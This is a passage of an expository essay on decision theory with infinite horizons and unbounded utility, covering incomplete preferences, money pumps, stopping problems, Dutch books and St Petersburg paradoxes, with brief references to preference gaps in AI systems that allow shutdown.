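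The agent may also never know when it has found the right policy. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its answer with a chosen confidence only if the process has a unique *Bellman-optimal* policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if one-step tests, first of the average and then of the bias, find no better action in any state. The condition is the same for all three kinds of optimality, so an agent that cares only about average reward can't get a guarantee in more processes than one that wants a Blackwell-optimal policy.

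Learning also makes the number of states infinite again. An agent's best next action can depend on everything it has observed, so the state has to include its record of observations, which can grow without limit. A policy that depends only on this record is stationary in the larger process, but it can still take a different action every day, as a policy that depends on the date can.

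## How can an agent choose when no option is best?

An agent with consistent preferences can still face a choice in which no option is best. It may be unable to compare some of the options, so that no option is at least as good as all the others. Or it may be able to compare every pair of options, but for each option there is a better one.

For rankings with gaps, economists distinguish two kinds of option. An *optimal* option is at least as good as every other available option. A *maximal* option only has to be one that no available option beats. Under a complete ranking the two are the same, but gaps separate them. In the three-state process from the previous section, going left produces x and going right produces y:

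- x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)
- y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...)

Overtaking, which asks whose running total stays ahead, leaves this pair unranked. Both options are therefore maximal and neither is optimal.

A finite list always has a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. The agent can find one by starting anywhere on the list and moving to a better option until none is left. Because its preferences have no cycles, it never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop.

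Economists who study growth compare infinitely many plans, so they have to prove that a maximal plan exists. David Gale did this in 1967 with a method like Ramsey's. Roughly, he measured how far each period falls short of the best level the economy can sustain forever, rather than how far it falls short of Bliss. A plan with an infinite total shortfall eventually falls behind, and the plan with the smallest finite total is optimal. Gale assumed that steady consumption gives more utility than fluctuating consumption with the same average, which stops good plans from alternating forever as x and y do. In 1970 William Brock relaxed this assumption and still showed that some plan is maximal, meaning that no other plan stays ahead of it by a fixed amount, though such a plan need not be optimal.

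### Can gaps cost the agent something?

An agent that picks any maximal option can end up worse off after several such choices in a row. Let w be the stream x with its first day lowered from 1 to 0.9. Then x is better than w, but w and y are also unranked, because w's lead over y alternates between 0.9 and −1.1.

Suppose the agent holds x. Before the first day begins, someone offers to swap x for y, and then to swap y for w. Neither swap gives the agent something worse than what it then holds. If it accepts both, it ends up with w when it could have kept x. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

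Money pumps matter for a popular argument about advanced AI, according to which "coherence theorems" show that an agent will choose strategies when others available to it are better in some respect and worse in none, unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, isn't about such strategies. The complete class theorem, also often cited, is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

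Thornley, who credits the three-option example to the philosopher Ruth Chang, points out that an agent facing a money pump doesn't have to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading x for y, it would then refuse w, which is worse than x. This doesn't go against its preferences, since w is no better than y.

The policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up x only if at least one later outcome is not worse than x. Suppose the policy then forbade an option because it is worse than x, and the only alternative were worse than that option. By transitivity, the alternative would also be worse than x, so every later outcome would be worse than x and the agent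 would have kept x.

The policy can fail when the agent lacks foresight. The agent might trade x for y, lose y unexpectedly, and then have to choose between two damaged versions of x, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley answers that the loss then results from the agent's ignorance rather than from the gaps in its preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell nevertheless argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. Suppose a coin is flipped. If it lands heads, the agent receives w and may swap it for y. If it lands tails, the agent receives y and may swap it for x. An agent that trades only when the new option is better refuses both swaps and ends up with w or y. Accepting both would have given it y or x with the same probabilities, which is clearly better. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent would gain by committing itself in advance,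 and that these commitments would remove the important gaps in its preferences.

Thornley replied in the comments that their argument is only about an agent that vetoes trades one at a time without looking ahead. This seems right about the coin example. An agent that compares whole plans rejects the plan of refusing both swaps. It still has three plans to choose from: accept both swaps, accept only after heads, or accept only after tails. If it applies overtaking to the expected utilities, these three are unranked against each other. The agent avoids the loss, but x and y remain unranked.

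Sami Petersen turned this approach into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from there on and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance is involved.

A remaining worry is that the agent may gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. This would matter for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that allow people to shut them down, which relies on gaps in the systems' preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way when it set off. He shows that if an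 agent hasn't foreseen all its options, facing the same options again never fills a gap in its preferences, and new options can fill only a limited number of gaps.

One commenter on Petersen's article objected that this moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. The objection doesn't affect the result about avoiding losses, but it matters to anyone who needs the agent to stay undecided later. A more important limit here is that Petersen's decision trees are finite, so they always contain a maximal plan.

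### Objectives with gaps

The idea of giving AI systems incomplete objectives predates this debate. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) considered systems that make decisions about human lives, such as those that allocate medical care. Ethicists have shown that several attractive principles for comparing populations together produce a cyclic ranking. Eckersley proposed either leaving some comparisons open or assigning probabilities to different complete rankings.

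He also proved that leaving a single comparison open is never enough to break a cycle. For example, one of the two conflicting sets of day swaps makes b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) as good as a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and the other makes a as good as c = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), but c has to be better than b. If the agent keeps the tie between a and b, transitivity makes c better than a, so it can't leave the comparison between a and c open. It has to give up both ties and leave those comparisons open, as overtaking does.

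Eckersley thought the biggest difficulty was how a system with such an objective should act. It might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but he found none of these ideal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually collect preference data by making people choose between two options, even options they can't compare. These forced choices can make a perfectly rational person look irrational. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that having several objectives doesn't by itself create gaps in an agent's preferences, since a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges may still be able to rank every basket.

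### When waiting is always better

A complete ranking compares every pair of options, but there may still be no best one. Suppose an agent can stop in any period it likes. Stopping in period n is worth n, and never stopping is worth 0. Stopping one period later is always better, so an agent that accepts every improvement never stops and gets 0, the worst result.

This agent's ranking of stopping times never changes, unlike that of an impatient agent that plans to collect a prize tomorrow and changes its mind when tomorrow comes. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because when the agent declines 10 and moves on to 11, it hasn't chosen anything worse than what it turned down. It obeys the policy in every period and still ends up with less than every payoff it declined.

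An agent can't work out when to stop by predicting its own later choices. It should wait if it expects to stop later, because the later payoff is higher, and stop now if it expects never to stop. Suppose it correctly predicts in which periods it would stop if it got that far. If there are none, it should stop immediately, which contradicts the prediction. If there is a last such period, it should also stop in the period after that, because it expects no later stop, and this again contradicts the prediction. If there are infinitely many, it should wait in each of them, because it always expects a later stop. So no prediction is both correct and consistent with the agent's preferences.

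If the agent can fix its stopping time in advance, it avoids getting 0, but it still has to pick a number. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss a similar choice, in which God lets someone live for any finite time they like. If the value of a longer life approaches a ceiling, the person can pick a very large number of years and lose almost nothing. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, no number comes close to a best choice. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices as more or less rational instead of asking which one is rational. Asking for two years is then more rational than asking for one.

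Gale described a more realistic case, in which someone has one cake and infinitely many days to eat it. Suppose the utility of a day is the square root of the share eaten. Eating the whole cake in one day gives 1, dividing it equally over 4 days gives 4 × 1/2 = 2, and dividing it equally over 100 days gives 10. If a plan has different amounts on two days, making those amounts equal improves it. The only plan with equal amounts on every day is to eat nothing, so no plan is maximal.

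### An infinite series of good bets

The philosopher Vann McGee used the same structure to argue against unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent finds favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows what each bet pays in dollars.

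| First tails on toss ... | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 |
| All bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The series continues in the same way forever. Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability 0. Each bet is favourable for an agent that values every dollar equally. Bet 1 has an expected value of $1.50, bet 2 of 25 cents, bet 3 of 12.5 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. But an agent that takes every bet loses $1 however the coin lands.

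An agent that takes only the first ten bets loses $1 with probability 511/512, breaks even with probability 1/1,024, and wins $3,069 with probability 1/1,024. Its expected gain is just under $2, which comes from the rare large win. Each further bet makes that win about twice as large and half as likely. With infinitely many bets, the win has probability zero, so the expected gain of $2 disappears. Each bet is unproblematic on its own, since it has only a few possible payoffs and a finite expected value.

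McGee concluded that rational agents must have bounded utility. According to a comment on the essay *Trust in Bayes*, he observed that when utilities stay within fixed limits, the expected value of a whole series of bets equals the sum of the bets' separate expected values. For example, suppose an agent gets no extra benefit from winnings above $1,000. After taking the first eight bets, it will refuse the ninth, because that bet trades a chance of winning $765 for half that chance of winning an amount worth only $1,000 to it.

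### Binding one's future choices

Arntzenius and colleagues reject McGee's conclusion. They think an agent can coherently prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, if the life would be long enough. Such an agent has unbounded utility. In their view, the mistake is to infer that the whole package of bets is favourable because each bet is.

That step is valid if the agent has finitely many packages to choose from. One of them must be best, and it must include every bet that improves any package it joins. With McGee's infinite series there may be no best package. The expected value of the first n bets rises toward $2 as n grows but never reaches it, while the full series is worth −$1. An agent that has to decide on all the bets at once should therefore take a large finite number of them. Some infinite packages, such as all the odd-numbered bets, have no expected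 value because the running total keeps swinging between positive and negative.

In the Satan's apple example, the choices come one after another. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve in turn, faster and faster, so that she makes all her choices within an hour. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple and can't cause her expulsion, because adding one piece to a finite number never makes it infinite.

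If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely intending to stop there isn't enough, because after a million pieces she still has reason to take one more. If she is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues say that she is rationally required to take every piece, and that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

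The commitment also has to be completely reliable. In a footnote, the authors credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with noticing that even a small, independent chance of lapsing at each step would ruin it. If Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against defending a decision rule by saying it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. He thinks this defense has surprising consequences in other debates. The defense does seem too permissive. An agent that always plans to collect a growing prize tomorrow could also avoid disaster by binding itself, yet we usually count its changing preferences as a defect.

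Bounded utility protects an agent from McGee's bets but not from Eve's problem, which can arise with one apple and a finite loss from expulsion. Each further piece she takes makes her better off as long as the total is finite, but taking infinitely many is much worse. Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek study this kind of sudden drop in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. They say that agents in such cases are open to money pumps even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

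### When a best plan exists

A continuity condition rules out these drops. It requires that if one plan is worse than a second, every plan that agrees with the first for long enough is also worse than the second. The stopping problem violates this condition. Never stopping is worse than stopping in period 1, but stopping in period 1,000,000 agrees with never stopping for 999,999 periods and is much better than stopping in period 1.

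If the agent has finitely many actions in each period, this condition guarantees a maximal plan. Suppose instead that every plan had a better rival. By the condition, each rival would also beat all plans that share the first n actions of the plan it beats, for some n. Finitely many rivals would then be enough to beat every plan. Otherwise, there would be a first action such that no finite set of rivals beat all the plans starting with it, then a second action for which the same was true, and so on. Following these actions forever would be a plan with its own rival, and that one rival would beat every plan with the same first n actions, a contradiction. But any finite list of rivals includes one that no rival on the list beats, so the list can't beat every plan. If the ranking is also complete, the maximal plan is optimal.

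Discounted totals satisfy the condition when rewards stay within fixed limits, because late enough periods then have too little combined weight to reverse a preference. A best plan therefore exists, and the same argument applies to expected rewards when chance affects what happens. Because the discount factor is constant, the agent has no reason to abandon the plan later and doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

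Neither discounting nor a limit on rewards guarantees a best choice on its own. If stopping in period n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, rewards never reach 1, but an agent that doesn't discount still has no best time to stop. If the reward is 2ⁿ, waiting is always better even at a discount factor of 0.9, because each delay multiplies the value by 1.8. A reward of n grows slowly enough that, with the same discount factor, the best choice is to stop in period 9 or 10, both worth about 3.87 today.

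Overtaking violates the continuity condition because later periods can reverse a lead of any size. Gale and Brock therefore needed assumptions about the economy as well as about preferences.

Discounting also gives the cake problem a solution. The amounts someone can eat form a continuous range, but a version of the same argument applies because the range includes its end points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to eat 19% of the remaining cake each day. At 0.99 the share falls to about 2%, and at 0.999 to about 0.2%. As the factor approaches 1, the best plan approaches never eating any cake.

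## Can preferences between gambles be consistent if the stakes are unlimited?

A single gamble can cause as much trouble as McGee's infinite series of bets. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the expected utility is infinite although every prize is finite.

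This is the St Petersburg lottery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the name comes from the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Petersburg, where Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on it in the eighteenth century.

### A ticket with no fair price

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) ask what a ticket for this lottery is worth to Lin, an imaginary agent who values every dollar equally. The prizes are $2, $4, $8 and so on. Lin prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

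Suppose a limited ticket pays nothing unless heads comes within the first n flips, so its expected value is n dollars. The full ticket never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars to Lin. This is true for every n, so she values the full ticket above any sum of money.

But the ticket isn't worth an infinite amount either. Suppose Lin owns a painting that she values above every finite sum. If she trades it for the ticket, she is certain to end up with a finite sum, so she prefers to keep the painting. Anything she could offer for the ticket is therefore worth either too little or too much.

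Hyperreal numbers can give infinite streams a value, but they don't help here. Suppose the ticket had an infinite hyperreal value v. An outcome worth v for certain would be better than every prize the ticket can give, so Lin would prefer it to the ticket, even though both are supposed to be worth v. The same argument works for surreal numbers and any other number system.

So far Lin has consistently ranked the ticket above all finite sums and below the painting. The contradictions come from principles for comparing mixtures of lotteries.

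### A lottery better than itself

Christiano's impossibility theorems assume unbounded utility, which he defines using a baseline outcome X0 and an infinite sequence of ever-better outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on. The agent prefers a coin flip between X0 and X2 to getting X1 for certain, a coin flip between X0 and X4 to getting X2 for certain, and so on. It also prefers a coin flip between X0 and X1 to X0 for certain.

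Christiano combines this with *dominance*, which requires that if each part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another, the first mixture is better. He applies it to the lottery

L = 1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X4 + ...

The fractions are probabilities. We can replace each outcome in L with the coin flip that the agent prefers to it:

| Outcome | Probability in L | Replacement | Resulting probabilities |
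|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1/2 | coin flip between X0 and X1 | 1/4 for X0, 1/4 for X1 |
| X1 | 1/4 | coin flip between X0 and X2 | 1/8 for X0, 1/8 for X2 |
| X2 | 1/8 | coin flip between X0 and X4 | 1/16 for X0, 1/16 for X4 |
| X4 | 1/16 | coin flip between X0 and X8 | 1/32 for X0, 1/32 for X8 |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than L. But it gives X0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2, and X1, X2 and X4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L would have to be better than itself.

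The contradiction arises only after infinitely many replacements. If the agent makes only the four in the table, the probability of X0 falls from 1/2 to 15/32 and the probability of X8 rises from 1/32 to 1/16, which is an improvement. Each further replacement moves the improvement to a better but less likely outcome, and after infinitely many replacements no improvement remains. The expected gain from McGee's bets disappears in the same way.

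Several readers of Christiano's essay therefore replied that dominance is sound for finite mixtures but shouldn't extend to infinite ones. Christiano considered a version of this reply in which all infinitely good lotteries are incomparable, but found it unsatisfying because the agent would have no reason to want an extra dollar in every outcome, or to double the probability of every good outcome.

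An agent can reject dominance for infinite mixtures without going that far. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. An agent who prefers stochastically dominant lotteries ranks L above a half chance of L, and L plus a dollar above L. This preference doesn't require ranking L above itself, because it depends only on the overall probabilities. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) develops a general decision theory from this principle.

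### Unlimited good and unlimited harm

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. Under this form, a mixture is better than a single outcome if every part of the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every part is worse.

Christiano uses a lottery whose outcomes alternate between good and bad. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and their utilities could be +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on. We can split the lottery into pairs, +1 with −3, +9 with −27, and so on. The first outcome in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 and the second pair is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 27 = −3. Every pair is worse than 0, so the lottery is worse than 0.

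But we can also leave +1 by itself and pair −3 with +9, −27 with +81, and so on. The first of these pairs is worth −2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 9 = 1 and the next is worth 9. Every part is better than 0, so the lottery is too.

Other sequences give a contradiction from different principles:

| Outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Pairs starting with the first outcome | +1 alone, then pairs |
|---|---|---|
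| +1, −3, +9, −27, +81, ... | all below 0 | all above 0 |
| +1, −2, +4, −8, +16, ... | all exactly 0 | +1, then all exactly 0 |
| +1, −2, +7, −14, +31, ... | all exactly 0 | all exactly 1 |

With the sequence +1, −2, +4, −8, Christiano assumes only that an agent indifferent between 0 and every part of a mixture is also indifferent between 0 and the whole mixture. Pairing the outcomes one way then makes the lottery exactly as good as 0. Pairing them the other way makes it a half chance of +1 and a half chance of something worth 0, which should be better than 0. This version of the argument requires that good and bad outcomes can balance exactly, which is a form of continuity.

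The sequence +1, −2, +7, −14 comes from Christiano's follow-up essay, where he weakens "better" to "at least as good". One pairing implies that 0 is at least as good as the lottery, and the other implies that the lottery is at least as good as +1, so 0 is at least as good as +1 by transitivity.

One commenter replied that St Petersburg cases are hard for every theory, so a strange result there is only a weak objection to any one of them. He suggested restricting principles like dominance so that they don't apply to gambles that are better than all their possible outcomes. Christiano answered that these theorems show an inconsistency, not just a strange result. He added that if every gamble in a mixture is better than a given outcome, but the mixture can fail to be as good as that outcome, the agent no longer maximises expected utility in any recognisable sense. The commenter's point is also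 weaker than it looks, because an agent with bounded utility can satisfy all these principles about mixtures.

### Certainty against a 75% chance

If only good outcomes are unlimited, an agent can satisfy the weaker, "at least as good" version of dominance by treating all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good. Christiano's follow-up rules this out by assuming transitivity and *intermediate mixtures*. Intermediate mixtures is the assumption that if one option is better than another, any gamble between the two is better than the worse option and worse than the better one.

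The proof compares two lotteries, P and Q, over the same outcomes as before:

| | X0 | X1 | X2 | X4 | X8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in P | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | 16/243 |
| Probability in Q | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | 64/729 |

P is the same as a 75% chance of Q and a 25% chance of X0. For example, Q gives X1 a probability of 8/27, so P gives it a probability of 3/4 × 8/27 = 2/9. Every outcome of Q other than X0 is better than X0, so Q is better than X0. By intermediate mixtures, P is therefore worse than Q.

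The weaker dominance principle gives the opposite result. Replacing X1 with X0 in P can't make P better, and it raises the probability of X0 to 5/9. We can match each better outcome with an equal probability of X0, which uses 4/9 of X0's probability and leaves 1/9. X2 and the X0 matched with it form a coin flip with a total probability of 8/27. The agent prefers this coin flip to X1, so replacing it with X1 can't make the lottery better. The same is true of replacing the coin flip between X0 and X4 with X2, and so on. These replacements turn P into Q, so P is at least as good as Q.

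An agent can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the principle of intermediate mixtures, but it may then be indifferent between getting Q for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of Q.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to stop trading probability for better prizes. The doubling in these theorems may seem unrealistic, since a sensible agent might at some point refuse to halve the probability, but in the paper's example each trade lowers it by only 0.1%. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so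 you will almost certainly die that night.

Each trade looks good, but making all of them looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A *timid* theory implies that it is sometimes better to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. A *reckless* theory implies that, for any prize you could have for certain, an arbitrarily small chance of some finite prize is better. The only other option is to give up transitivity, so that each trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket isn't better than the original.

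An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. The devil's trades also lead to Christiano's assumption. After 693 trades the probability is just under 1/2, so by transitivity an agent that accepts them prefers a 1/2 chance of 10⁶⁹³ years to one year for certain. If it would accept similar trades from any starting point, there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good for it as the last.

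Even without expected utility theory, a reckless agent faces a version of the St Petersburg lottery. For any prize x₀, recklessness implies that there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for certain. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some prize x₂ is better than getting x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some prize x₃ is better than getting x₂ for certain, and so on.

Let G be the lottery that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. G is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and nothing otherwise, because it never pays less, and that chance is better than x₁. So G is better than x₁ and, by the same reasoning, better than every other prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas find it very plausible that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Applied to G, this principle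 implies that G is better than itself.

Recklessness also leads to what they call *infinity obsession*. Suppose an agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous but finite lifespan to living 100 more years for certain. It should then prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever to those 100 years. The same is true for any nonzero probability and any finite lifespan, so the agent would accept a finite lifespan only if it were certain that eternal life was impossible.

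These arguments make timidity look better, but it also has problems. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against chasing tiny probabilities without giving up other very plausible principles. Its premises include a minimal form of dominance and *acyclicity*, a condition weaker than transitivity that only rules out cycles of strict preference.

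### Paying not to know

An agent with unlimited stakes can also lose money when choosing among only a few options. Russell and Isaacs imagine that Lin holds a St Petersburg ticket. Someone will tell her what it pays unless she gives him $50 to stay away. Once she knows the result, she can pay $100 to swap her ticket for a fresh one.

Suppose Lin learns that her ticket pays $1,024. She values a fresh ticket above any finite sum, even after paying $100 for it, so she swaps. The swap has a 1,023/1,024 probability of leaving her with less money than she had. She would make the same choice after any other result, so if someone offered her another swap after each one, she would keep paying $100.

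Lin can foresee that if she hears the result, she will pay $100 to swap her ticket for a fresh one. Before she hears it, a fresh ticket is no better than the one she has, because both have the same probabilities. She would rather keep her ticket and lose $50, so she pays the man $50 to stay away. But if she had listened for free and kept her ticket, she would have been $50 richer whatever the result. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy is sure to turn out better.

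She also rejects good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values has seen what Lin's ticket pays, but may only tell her what to do. Whatever the ticket pays, the friend will tell her to pay $100 to swap it for another of the same kind. Lin should presumably follow this advice, since her friend knows more than she does, but by her own current preferences the swap is a mistake.

These problems have a common source. Russell and Isaacs propose the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, which concerns questions with countably many answers, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given at least one answer, it is better overall. Lin violates this principle when she compares two separate St Petersburg tickets. Given any result for the first ticket, she prefers the second, and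 given any result for the second, she prefers the first. The principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

When the question has finitely many answers, this is essentially the Sure Thing Principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, a central part of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's principle for the usual reasons should also accept the countable version. The usual reasons are that a rational agent shouldn't choose dominated strategies, pay to avoid information or reject the advice of a better-informed friend. None of these reasons depends on how many answers the question has, and even an ordinary question, such as what someone will see out of a window, may have no finite list of possible answers.

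Russell and Isaacs reject the defence, also raised in the previous section, that Lin is rational and merely unable to bind herself. They argue that in McGee's case there may be no best strategy, but Lin has only a few strategies, and none of the others dominates listening and keeping her ticket. They add that if being unable to bind herself excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate Savage's finite principle.

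This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts the finite principle for these reasons, but it has less force against those who already reject it. Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to conclude, because it also seems reasonable to prefer any chance, however small, of a long enough life to one dollar. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), however, aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

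Lin's problem may arise in practice, even though nobody could guarantee to pay every St Petersburg prize. An agent that is uncertain how large the future will be may already face a lottery with the same structure. Christiano says he became unhappy with unbounded utility while trying to answer practical questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. When he measured value by the size of the population, he couldn't get coherent answers.

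The results differ in what they assume about the ranking:

| Result | Unlimited outcomes | Principle about infinite mixtures | Assumptions about the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lottery L | good | better in every part, so better | no completeness, transitivity or continuity |
| Christiano, +1, −3, +9, ... | good and bad | every part better than one outcome, so better | no completeness, transitivity or continuity |
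| Christiano, +1, −2, +4, ... | good and bad | every part as good as one outcome, so as good | transitivity and a form of continuity |
| Christiano, P and Q | good | at least as good in every part, so at least as good | transitivity |
| Christiano, +1, −2, +7, ... | good and bad | every part at least as good as one outcome, so at least as good | transitivity |
| Beckstead and Thomas, lottery G | good | better than every possible outcome, so better | transitivity |
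| Russell and Isaacs, Lin | good | Countable Sure Thing Principle | completeness and transitivity |

Most of the results don't need completeness, so an agent can't avoid them just by leaving some lotteries unranked. It has to reject one of the principles about mixtures or another of the assumptions. Dropping continuity helps only with the sequence +1, −2, +4.

### Gambles shared between people

Stochastic dominance avoids these contradictions, but it can conflict with treating people equally. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, compares two ways of arranging the same prizes for Ann and Bob. In one, both receive the same St Petersburg prize. In the other, a separate coin flip decides who receives twice that prize and who receives 2.

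| First heads on flip ... | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Same prize: each person | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Same prize: total | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Different prizes: lucky person | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Different prizes: other person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Different prizes: total | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Ann has the same chances in both arrangements. In the second, where the prizes differ, she still has a 1/2 chance of getting 2, a 1/4 chance of getting 4, a 1/8 chance of getting 8, and so on. The same is true of Bob, so neither has a reason to prefer either arrangement. But the total is 2 units higher in the second arrangement however the coins land. If outcomes with higher totals are better, stochastic dominance requires preferring the second arrangement.

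Ann and Bob could also be two days in the life of a perfectly patient agent. If the possible utility of a single day has no upper limit, the agent can't always judge a gamble by looking at each day's prospects separately, even if it lives for only two days.

Goodsell's main result concerns *Anteriority*, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chance of existing and the same chance of each level of welfare. The result doesn't depend on adding up utilities or on people having different levels of welfare.

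In his example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails and then randomly presses either a red or a blue button. If it took n tosses, the blue button will create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. You have to choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. If you choose red, exactly one of the planets gets new people, and if you choose blue, either both planets do or neither does.

| Total number of new people | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
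|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| You choose blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The choice doesn't change any possible person's chance of existing, so Anteriority implies that the two options are equally good. But the only difference between the probabilities in the table is that red gives a 1/2 chance of two people where blue gives a 1/2 chance of none. Red stochastically dominates blue if these people's lives are good and more good lives are better, while blue is better if their lives are terrible. This comparison assumes that a person on Jupiter counts the same as a person on Saturn with equal welfare, which is a kind of impartiality similar to finite anonymity.

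Goodsell thinks we must reject Anteriority because stochastic dominance is more fundamental. The best choice for Jupiter then depends on which button creates people on Saturn, even though nothing you do affects Saturn.

*On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) uses a similar arrangement to argue against *Separability*, the principle that what happens far away and beyond our influence shouldn't affect which option is best here. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Let X and Y be lotteries that each create 1, 3, 7, ... happy lives with the same probabilities. W is better than either. Separability therefore implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

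But X and Y can depend on the same coin flips as W. One extra coin flip decides which of X and Y creates a single life, and the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Each then has the right probabilities, and together they always create twice as many lives as W, which is also the total from having W in both places. If only the number of happy lives matters, X and Y together must be as good as W in both places, which contradicts Separability.

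This weakens an argument for recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas point out that under a timid theory, the best option may depend on events in remote regions that nobody can affect. Russell shows that Separability, together with modest assumptions about preferring much larger populations, implies recklessness. But a reckless agent that respects stochastic dominance violates Separability for lotteries like W, X and Y, so it must sometimes let distant events affect its choices too.

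## Must a consistent agent have bounded utility?

An agent with bounded utility avoids all the contradictions that come with unlimited stakes. Every lottery then has a finite expected utility, even one with infinitely many outcomes, and improving every part of a mixture always improves the whole. But some of the theorems behind expected utility don't require a bound. Whether a theorem's assumptions imply one depends mostly on which gambles the agent has to rank.

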